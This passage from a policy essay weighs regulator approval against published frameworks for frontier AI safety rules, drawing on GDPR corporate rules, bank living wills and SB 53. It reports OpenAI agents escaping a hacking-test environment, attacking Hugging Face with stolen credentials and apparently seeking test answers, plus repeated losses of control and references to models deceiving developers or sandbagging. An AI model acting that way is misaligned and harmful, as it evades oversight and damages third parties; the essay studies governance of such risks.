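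Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on a handful of companies and leaves start-ups alone. This narrow scope could limit the cost of checking, since a few verifiers could probably cover the whole top tier.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been pitching to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a company and its frontier models. The company could pay the evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the results. The evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists.

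Anthropic's draft bill would leave most of the checking to private evaluators, so it belongs with the FRONTIER Act, although it is sometimes described as a plan to let the government block models. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge in Washington would decide whether to block the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws.

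Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it put into effect the policy framework the company had been promoting since June. Rozen (2026) reported at the time in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* that Anthropic wanted Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models, and to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. In the June document, Anthropic (2026) says it is more confident about some parts than others.

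Many safety advocates thought the draft fell short of that standard. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said the draft arguably made stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. A law that lets the government intervene *only* above a high threshold can take away powers it might otherwise have used. The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of this problem, because its emergency orders would be the only federal means of restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. By 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

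### The government sets the standard or approves each model

The case for model approval often begins with medicine. *Certified Safe* describes how, in 1937, an American company started selling a liquid drug for strep throat after its own laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. Supporters of model approval want it in place before AI can cause a comparable disaster.

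*Certified Safe* bases its procedure on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. Before training a model above a large computing threshold, a company needs an authorisation that covers the training timeline, the expected growth in the model's capabilities and the agreed security measures. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, once the company has shown that the model meets them, the regulator issues a document stating the conditions for release and the precautions the company must maintain afterwards.

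Aircraft certification has an impressive record. *Certified Safe* (2024) counted two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. But aviation regulators have a good idea of what makes a plane safe. Two of the paper's five challenges for AI are writing a complete list of requirements and designing experiments that reliably show each one is met. The others are unapproved use inside the company, a computing threshold that might catch safe models, and harm to innovation. The paper therefore recommends urgently improving evaluations and starting work on release requirements, so that approval can work in future.

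Braithwaite's interviews suggest another difficulty. An executive at a drug company in Australia told him that it was the health department's job to find out whether the company had faked research results. An American executive said that when his colleagues couldn't agree whether a drug was safe, they sometimes let the regulator decide. If a regulator approves every AI model, some developers may likewise stop asking whether a model is safe and consider only whether it will pass. Rule approval carries less of this risk because the company still decides whether to release each model.

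Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the government to write the standard. In the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), she proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop measurable safety standards and update them as AI changes. She also proposes that companies not release a covered model until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets those standards. Although the auditors might be private, the government-written standard and the pre-release audit put her proposal closer to model approval than to regulatory markets.

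At a separate hearing, Cantwell argued that federal experts, including those at the National Laboratories, must lead testing (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). The government knows things that companies don't, particularly about nuclear weapons and biodefence. Her framework leaves many details open because it is a set of principles for Congress rather than a bill (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

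Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, replied for the Cato Institute that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. This objection is to having several checkers more than to any particular one, and the FRONTIER Act would partly address it.

Senators from both parties were also negotiating a safety bill in September (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and give the government power to block unsafe models. A duty of care is much broader than a NIST standard, since it requires a company to be careful but someone else decides later what that involved.

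### Who turns a principle into a rule

*From Principles to Rules* places safety requirements on a spectrum. At one end are principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and at the other are specific rules, such as requiring a developer to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Policymakers can choose a different point for each requirement and change it over time. They also have to decide who fills in the details.

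It recommends starting mostly with broad principles, having regulators and third parties closely watch how companies carry them out, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. Regulation should then probably become more specific. This approach involves much closer oversight than only having companies publish their frameworks, but it doesn't require a regulator to approve each one in advance.

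The advice rests on seven assumptions. Two of them are that experts understand the risks poorly and that many safety practices are still immature. If so, detailed rules written now would probably be wrong. The paper also assumes that developers are best placed to improve those practices, which is a reason to let them draft the rules, but that their incentives don't match the public interest, which is a reason to oversee them. It assumes that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can assess a company's practices. Finally, it assumes that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. Someone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more specific rules from the start.

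The four positions differ on who settles the details of the rules. Braithwaite would have the company write them and a regulator accept or return them. California lets the company write them and publish the result. Under regulatory markets, a private regulator works out what the government's chosen outcome requires, and under Cantwell's framework NIST does. A detailed government standard would make companies easiest to compare, but it would be the hardest to get right while the assumptions in *From Principles to Rules* hold.

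### The factual questions that divide them

Some of this disagreement is about values. People differ on how much risk is worth taking for a useful technology, and no study of regulators will settle that. But the positions also depend on four questions of fact:

- Does a regulator's review make rules stricter than the company would have written anyway? If it doesn't, there is little reason to wait for approval.
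- Are approved rules easier to enforce than published ones? Braithwaite's accounting example suggests that they should be.
- How long does approval take, and what happens in the meantime? A delay of a few weeks might be a small price for better rules.
- Would the regulator end up serving the companies, or simply fail to keep up with them? Private verifiers might do no better, since the companies they check would also be their customers.

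## Does a regulator's review make company rules stricter?

The most direct test would be to compare a company's first draft with the text its regulator approves, but the authorities don't publish early drafts of binding corporate rules (BCRs). They do publish the opinions of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), and an opinion demanding changes would be good evidence that review has some effect. However, the EDPB had no open questions about Nokia's rules in 2025, and according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU DPAs adopt BCR opinions*, it also gave favourable opinions on the rules of Equinix and ExxonMobil in 2019.

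Like the EDPB's unanimous votes, the favourable opinions are weak evidence of how much review changes company rules, because the opinions would be favourable whether the earlier stages had transformed the drafts or barely changed them.

### How single cases became a general standard

The general standard for BCRs has clearly become stricter, and review seems to have contributed. The EDPB (2022) said that its draft Recommendations 1/2022 built on agreements the authorities had reached while reviewing particular applications under the GDPR. A change that authorities required of one company in 2019, over its objections, may therefore have become a requirement for every other group in 2023, including groups that already had approval.

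The table shows some of the changes from the 2018 standard, as McDermott Will & Emery and Bird & Bird's *Finalised updates to EU BCRs* describe them.

| Subject | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data breaches | Tell the group's privacy staff, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | Also tell the data protection authority |
| Changes that could reduce protection | Report them promptly | Report them in advance |
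| Annual report to the authorities | Only if something has changed | Every year |
| Telling individuals about changes | If they ask | Without waiting for them to ask |
| Inspections | Accept audits | Accept audits, explicitly including on-site inspections |
| Funds to pay compensation | Confirm when applying | Confirm every year |

Most of these changes give someone outside the company more information or more power. For example, if a group has to report a change in advance, the authorities can object before anyone loses a protection.

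However, some of the tightening had little to do with reviewing applications. The new rule on data breaches mostly copies the GDPR's. Bird & Bird think that the main reason for the update was *Schrems II*, the 2020 judgment on foreign surveillance, and that the new duties on government requests for data largely repeat the European Commission's standard contractual clauses. Companies that use those clauses took on much the same duties without seeking approval, so approval added little to this part of the standard.

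Approval does give regulators leverage. A new applicant can't get its rules approved until they meet the current standard, whereas a company that only receives guidance can ignore it. Regulators have less leverage over groups that already have approval. McDermott Will & Emery expected that some lead authorities wouldn't be able to examine the 2024 updates closely right away, and that the quality of the checks would depend on how many updates arrived at once and how many staff the authority had.

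### What noyb and CIPL wanted to change

The EDPB invited comments on the draft before adopting it. In its reply, noyb, the Vienna privacy group that Max Schrems co-founded, thought the authorities were checking too little. CIPL (2023), a think tank inside the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth that also gets money from 90 member companies, also replied and thought the authorities were asking for too much.

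noyb did not complain that the required text was weak. Its objection was that approval leaves out the hardest question, which is whether the law in the destination country allows the recipient to keep the group's promises. In *Schrems II* the court left that question mainly to the exporter, but the case was about standard clauses, and authorities usually don't know about those transfers in advance. With BCRs, the group has to describe its transfers and wait for approval, so noyb thought the authorities were well placed to check. It wanted applicants to hand over their assessments of foreign law, along with any extra protections they planned, and the authorities to approve both. It also found it contradictory for an authority to confirm that BCRs provide appropriate safeguards while warning that the exporter might need to add more.

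The European Data Protection Board kept this part of the draft. That decision is understandable, because a large group may send data to dozens of countries whose laws keep changing, so an approved assessment could soon be out of date.

CIPL argued that some of the requirements would burden companies and individuals without improving anyone's protection. It sent detailed requests, some of which are reflected in the final text.

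| Request | Who asked | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the assessment of foreign law and any extra protections | noyb | No |
| Accept web forms for complaints | CIPL | Yes |
| Give groups with existing approval time to adapt | CIPL | Yes, until their 2024 update |
| Let groups tell individuals about updates by publishing the new version | CIPL | Yes, as one way to do it |
| Drop the complete list of legal grounds for using data | CIPL | No |
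| Drop registration numbers from the public list of companies | CIPL | No, where a company has one |
| Let the group show compliance centrally, instead of each company | CIPL | No |

(Other organisations may have asked for the same things, so CIPL can't necessarily take the credit.)

Most of the EDPB's concessions concerned convenience, and it did not adopt CIPL's more ambitious ideas. CIPL wanted accredited private bodies to do the reviewing, with an authority giving only the final approval. It also raised the possibility that companies might one day certify themselves, as they had under Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending data to the United States that the court struck down in *Schrems II*.

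These comments suggest that the standard burdens companies, but that doesn't necessarily make it protective. CIPL's best example is the list of legal grounds. A company can't foresee every product it will develop, so CIPL expected companies to list every ground they might conceivably need, to avoid having to amend their rules later. The list would then be complete but give readers almost no information.

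CIPL also warned that companies would choose other ways to transfer data if BCRs became more demanding than standard clauses. This limits how strict the authorities can be without losing the companies they most want to influence. A compulsory scheme for AI frameworks wouldn't have this problem within one country, although a company might delay releasing a model there.

### AI frameworks have no equivalent checklist

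BCR reviewers can check a draft against the EDPB's table of requirements, and the final rules must match the GDPR's level of protection. Reviewers may argue with the company about whether its training programme is good enough, but the GDPR already requires it to have one.

A regulator reviewing an AI framework could easily notice a missing topic, such as cyberattacks, which the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy don't cover. It would be harder to judge whether OpenAI's Critical threshold is too high, because no law sets how capable a model may become before its developer has to stop, and there is no accepted level of protection for the safeguards to meet.

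The closest thing to a completed table for AI is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if its text could hardly be better. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

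Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by copying the best text any of the twelve had written on each criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria, and one company scored 80% and 10% while another scored 20% and 40%. Their averages would be 45% and 30%, but the peer ceiling would be 60%, the average of 80% and 40%.

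| Area | Median company | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysis of risks, such as setting thresholds | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

This is the best argument that review could make AI frameworks stricter even without an agreed standard. A regulator could tell each company to match what a competitor had already promised, and the company would find it hard to claim that this was impossible. If every company matched that promise, the median would triple. Data protection authorities seem to do something similar when they turn agreements reached on one application into requirements for all applications.

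The gains would be largest in governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Regulators know a lot about both from banking and other industries. In risk analysis, a company that copied the best competitor on every point would still score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it was willing to accept, so a reviewer would have no good example to impose on the others.

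The scores have limits as a measure of strictness. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, and not whether the commitment was any good, so a company could do well on thresholds that were far too high. They also admit that scoring involves judgment. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, which also considers things outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. A regulator would have to choose between such yardsticks, and that choice might matter more to the companies than the review itself. (SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third. And the study covers the version of Anthropic's policy from May 2025, before the company rewrote it.)

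The study contains one good example of a change that a reviewer might have stopped. xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds but left them out of the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capabilities. A regulator could have asked xAI why it removed the thresholds, even without a theory of acceptable risk.

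### Could repeated review build a standard?

A supporter of rule approval might reply that the lack of a standard is temporary. Reviewers would start with rough judgments, learn from each framework and eventually write down what they expect, as the data protection authorities did.

Binding corporate rules (BCRs) are only partial evidence that a regulator's review would make AI companies' rules stricter. Data protection authorities were filling in the details of existing law, and they had a steady supply of applications from different industries. They also learned of their mistakes through complaints and court cases. AI regulators would see perhaps a dozen companies, although those companies revise their frameworks often. They would learn something from incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, but they could not reasonably wait for a catastrophe to find out that a threshold was too high.

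American banking offers a closer test because the law gave reviewers very little guidance. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could go bankrupt without bringing down the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans. A bank has to fix its plan if both agencies find that it would not allow an orderly bankruptcy or is "not credible", a term the law doesn't define. If the bank doesn't fix it, the agencies can impose tighter requirements or restrict its business.

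In August 2014 the agencies criticised the plans of eleven banks, partly for unrealistic assumptions about how customers and other firms would behave in a crisis. The FDIC considered the plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve didn't join that finding, so the agencies did not formally reject them. The banks submitted new plans in 2015. In April 2016 the agencies jointly rejected five of the eight they had reviewed, from Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. They gave those five banks until 1 October to correct the faults.

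One fault in JPMorgan's plan was that the bank had no adequate way to estimate how much cash its main subsidiaries would need during a bankruptcy and make sure they could get it. JPMorgan responded by changing its corporate structure as well as the plan. It set up an intermediate holding company, moved most of the parent's assets into it and had it agree to support the main subsidiaries if the parent failed. Bank of America made a similar arrangement.

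In December the agencies accepted the corrections from four of the banks. Wells Fargo had still not fixed two of its three faults, one of them in its plans for keeping shared services running. The agencies barred it from setting up international banking entities or buying any non-bank subsidiary until it fixed them. It submitted another version, which they accepted in April 2017. When they reviewed the eight banks' next full plans later that year, they found shortcomings in four but rejected none.

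I think this is the strongest evidence that review with the power to reject can change what companies write, and even how they organise themselves. Over several rounds, reviewers also turned a vague word into detailed expectations. The 2014 criticism produced improvements too, so the threat of rejection can't explain all of the change. But five banks had still not done enough a year later, and four of them fixed the problems within six months of the formal rejection.

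Reviewing AI frameworks would be harder than reviewing the banks' plans, because an AI regulator would be asking for a plan against a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. Bank regulators already knew how to measure cash and capital, and they had watched Lehman Brothers go bankrupt in 2008. They understood roughly how a bank fails, so they could tell JPMorgan what was missing from its plan. Even so, nobody will know whether the revised plans work unless one of the banks collapses. With no past failures to learn from, an AI regulator might get longer and more precise frameworks without knowing whether they were safer.

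### Do companies write vaguer rules when the rules bind them?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that are hard to break. We can check whether this happens at OpenAI, which now has both a voluntary framework and a legal one. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". The document is OpenAI's official framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it must write under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI still uses its voluntary Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices it says go beyond the law.

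The legal document is stricter in some ways. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, whereas OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Its threshold for severe harm is an incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, while the framework's is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI also promises to reassess the legal document at least once a year and to publish its reasons for material changes within 30 days. The laws require much of this, so they have made OpenAI write about things it had previously left out.

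The thresholds for cyberattacks have hardly changed. The highest level, Tier 3, has almost the same wording as Critical in the Preparedness Framework. The big difference is that Critical triggers a halt to development under the voluntary framework, while the legal document doesn't call for one at Tier 3. The document commits OpenAI not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable using a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

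Other parts are also loose. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for advice. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. By contrast, even the first version of its voluntary framework limited both the development and release of models, according to the summary in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI governance documents.

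So if OpenAI kept developing a Critical model without the required safeguards, it would break its voluntary framework but apparently not the one that California can enforce. Anthropic also keeps its legal document separate from its better-known voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues chose to score the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive.

Two leading companies have kept some of their most demanding promises out of the documents a state can fine them for breaking, as one would expect if legal liability discouraged precision. This doesn't prove that liability made the companies vaguer. Neither law required OpenAI to include a duty to halt, and a lawyer asked to write a document that meets the legal requirements will naturally add nothing beyond them. The full version that OpenAI gives to the EU's AI Office may also be more specific than the public summary.

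A regulator with the power to reject a company's rules could demand changes. In a BCR application, a group that describes its transfers too vaguely must be able to explain why it can't say more. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to approve OpenAI's legal framework until it included the duty to halt. In California nobody can refuse approval, so the company bears the legal risk of writing a precise rule and gets little in return.

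But approval wouldn't remove the incentive, as CIPL's point about listing every legal ground shows. OpenAI might respond to such a demand by weakening the duty to halt in both documents. The regulator would then need to know how strict a duty to insist on, and it has no standard for that. Approval would probably help most where a company had already voluntarily made a clear promise and the regulator only had to keep it in the binding text.

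### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence on BCRs is probably in the authorities' files. A researcher could request the first and final drafts of, say, twenty groups' rules, and count how many changes gave individuals more protection and how many only fixed the wording. She would also need to check whether similar companies that use standard clauses made their internal privacy policies stricter over the same years without a review.

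For AI, someone could start by scoring OpenAI's two frameworks on the same 65 criteria, which would show how much weaker the legal one is overall. The AI Office could publish the changes it asks companies to make to their frameworks and whether they make them, even without naming the companies. New York will provide another test from January 2027, when it begins to require more detailed frameworks without requiring approval. The case for making companies wait for a regulator's approval will weaken if they respond with precise commitments, and strengthen if they write longer documents in which they still "may" do most things.

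## Does approval make company rules easier to enforce?

An authority can enforce a company's own rules only if the company has a legal duty to follow them and the rules are specific enough for a court to tell when the company has broken one. The authority also needs a way to find out about breaches, and the company must not be able to delete a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

Approval provides some of this, and California's SB 53 provides some of it without approval.

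| What enforcement needs | Approval of BCRs | SB 53, without approval |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to follow the rules | The group must bind its own companies, but the GDPR sets no fine for breaking BCRs as such | Yes, with fines |
| Specific rules | Reviewers can send vague text back | The law lists topics and leaves the wording to the company |
| A way to detect breaches | The group agrees to audits and inspections | Incident reports, risk summaries and protection for whistleblowers |
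| Limits on rewriting | Advance notice of weaker rules, which may need a new approval | The company publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |

SB 53 does better on the basic duty, which a legislature can create without requiring approval. The clearest advantage of approval is that it can limit how freely companies rewrite their rules, because a company that needs permission to adopt a rule can also be required to get permission to drop it. Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026 shows how much such a limit might matter.

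### Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause

Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage.

By May 2025 the promise was more detailed. In version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed the company's ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would pause training until that security was ready. If it couldn't adequately protect an existing model even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the risk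 was theft, delete the weights.

A footnote weakened all this by allowing Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. GovAI notes that the 2023 version had allowed something like this only in an "extreme emergency", and that Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version.

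Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training if the required security isn't ready | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own standard | Anthropic starts from a lower standard and may raise it |
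| AI that could replace an entry-level researcher | Make a case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable | No threshold at this level |
| AI that could double the pace of AI progress | Security against theft by governments, at a minimum | Security research and monitoring; security against governments becomes a recommendation to the industry |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Keep them | Keep them |

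Anthropic changed its research thresholds just as one of them might have started to apply. On 10 February, it concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it wasn't ignoring the problem, but a regulator would surely have asked why it removed the rule at that point.

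Similarly, in May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections and narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the systems that process model weights.

#### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would end up leading the field, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to study the safety of the most advanced models.

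Anthropic also said its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the higher security standards looked impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic could have defined those standards loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

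GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause.

According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

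GovAI's reviewers were also negative at first, mainly because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They later became more positive, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and partly because they preferred honesty about this to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

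Anthropic could change any part of the old policy with its board's approval, so dropping the commitment was not a breach, even if it felt like one to people who had relied on it.

#### What an approving regulator could have done

If Anthropic had needed a regulator's approval for version 3.0, as a corporate group might for a change that weakens its BCRs, the regulator would have seen the draft in advance. It could have asked for the evidence behind the draft, such as evidence on which security standards were really out of reach. It could have kept the research threshold in place until Anthropic had a replacement. It could also have accepted the end of the pause in exchange for commitments like those GovAI suggested.

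An outright refusal would have been harder to justify. If only Anthropic needed approval, the regulator would have held one company to a burdensome promise that its competitors had never made, and the competitors would have learned not to make similar ones. If every frontier developer needed approval, the regulator could have imposed the same duty to pause on all of them, and Anthropic's main argument would have been much weaker, at least within that regulator's territory. Either way, the ambiguous thresholds would have remained a problem, since a regulator can't order a company to pause at a threshold that nobody can measure.

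Anthropic seems to agree with much of this. In version 3.0 it says the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

SB 53 did not prevent the rewrite, because Anthropic had put its legal commitments in a separate compliance framework. An approval requirement would have the same gap if it covered only the document a company files to comply with the law.

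### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 by not following its own framework came about a month after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework.

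The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and the company's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

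The Midas Project did not think OpenAI could prove its point, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

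Approval would have helped with part of this dispute. If reviewers had asked OpenAI when the safeguards applied, its answer would have been on file long before there was a model to release, and OpenAI would have found it difficult to adopt a narrower reading later. But the reviewers might not have noticed the problem, because ambiguities are much easier to spot once they affect an actual model. Approval also would not have provided a reliable test for long-range autonomy, so the two sides could have agreed on what the rule meant and still disagreed about whether OpenAI had broken it.

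The complaint also shows the risk of treating a voluntary framework as a legal one. A similar complaint today would probably have to be based on OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework, which is looser in several places.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In an August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials in other states wrote that the attack involved more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face said that the agents had reached five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the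 answers to a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It announced the incident on 21 July.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

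OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for spotting agents that don't follow its instructions.

#### The legal basis

The complaint's title page cites two laws that are much older than SB 53. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. California wants court orders to make OpenAI change its practices, and wants it to give up any profits from them. The state is also asking for $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI entities for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*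 (2026).

The argument draws on OpenAI's own rules, although the title page does not mention SB 53. The introduction says that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It calls these assurances misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which it does not name at that point. Under this theory, OpenAI's wrong is deceiving the public, and its failure to follow its policies helps to prove the deception.

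There may be good reasons to proceed this way. Frameworks under SB 53 deal with catastrophic risk, meaning an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, and the Hugging Face attack was nowhere near that. To show that OpenAI misled the public, the state doesn't have to argue about whether a particular clause of a framework covered the July test. (It could still use SB 53 in principle, since a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice.)

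The disadvantage is that the penalties are much smaller. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, 400 times as much. If a court counted one violation by each OpenAI entity for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements or the number of people who relied on them. Court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models could also cost it far more than the fines.

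Private groups are also suing under the same law. Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other organisations filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The complaint concerns the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which AI agents acted without human control.

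California sued OpenAI about four months after the attack was announced, without having approved any of the company's rules. By contrast, there is no well-known case of an authority punishing a group for breaking approved BCRs. Enforcement clearly doesn't require approval, but approval might have simplified California's case. If a regulator had approved a specific rule on isolating models during hacking tests, the state could have compared OpenAI's conduct in July with that rule.

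### How anyone finds out about a breach

Hugging Face was almost certain to notice an attack on its own systems. But most breaches of a safety framework, such as a company skipping a test or ignoring an alert, have no victim who would notice.

SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", but the definition is narrow. According to Kodama and Chen, it covers the following:

- death or injury from loss of control over a model
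- a catastrophic risk that becomes real
- access to a model's weights without permission, if it leads to death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

The Hugging Face attack might not fit any of these, unless the agents deceived OpenAI in the process. The EU's Code of Practice is broader. Companies that sign it have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

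Voluntary disclosure leaves gaps too. California's complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, according to Xinhua. Some of the others may have been trivial, but outsiders can't judge that without the details. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A regulator that approves a company's rules can make access to records a condition of approval, as the authorities do with BCRs. A legislature could also require this access without an approval process.

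#### What compliance reviews can find

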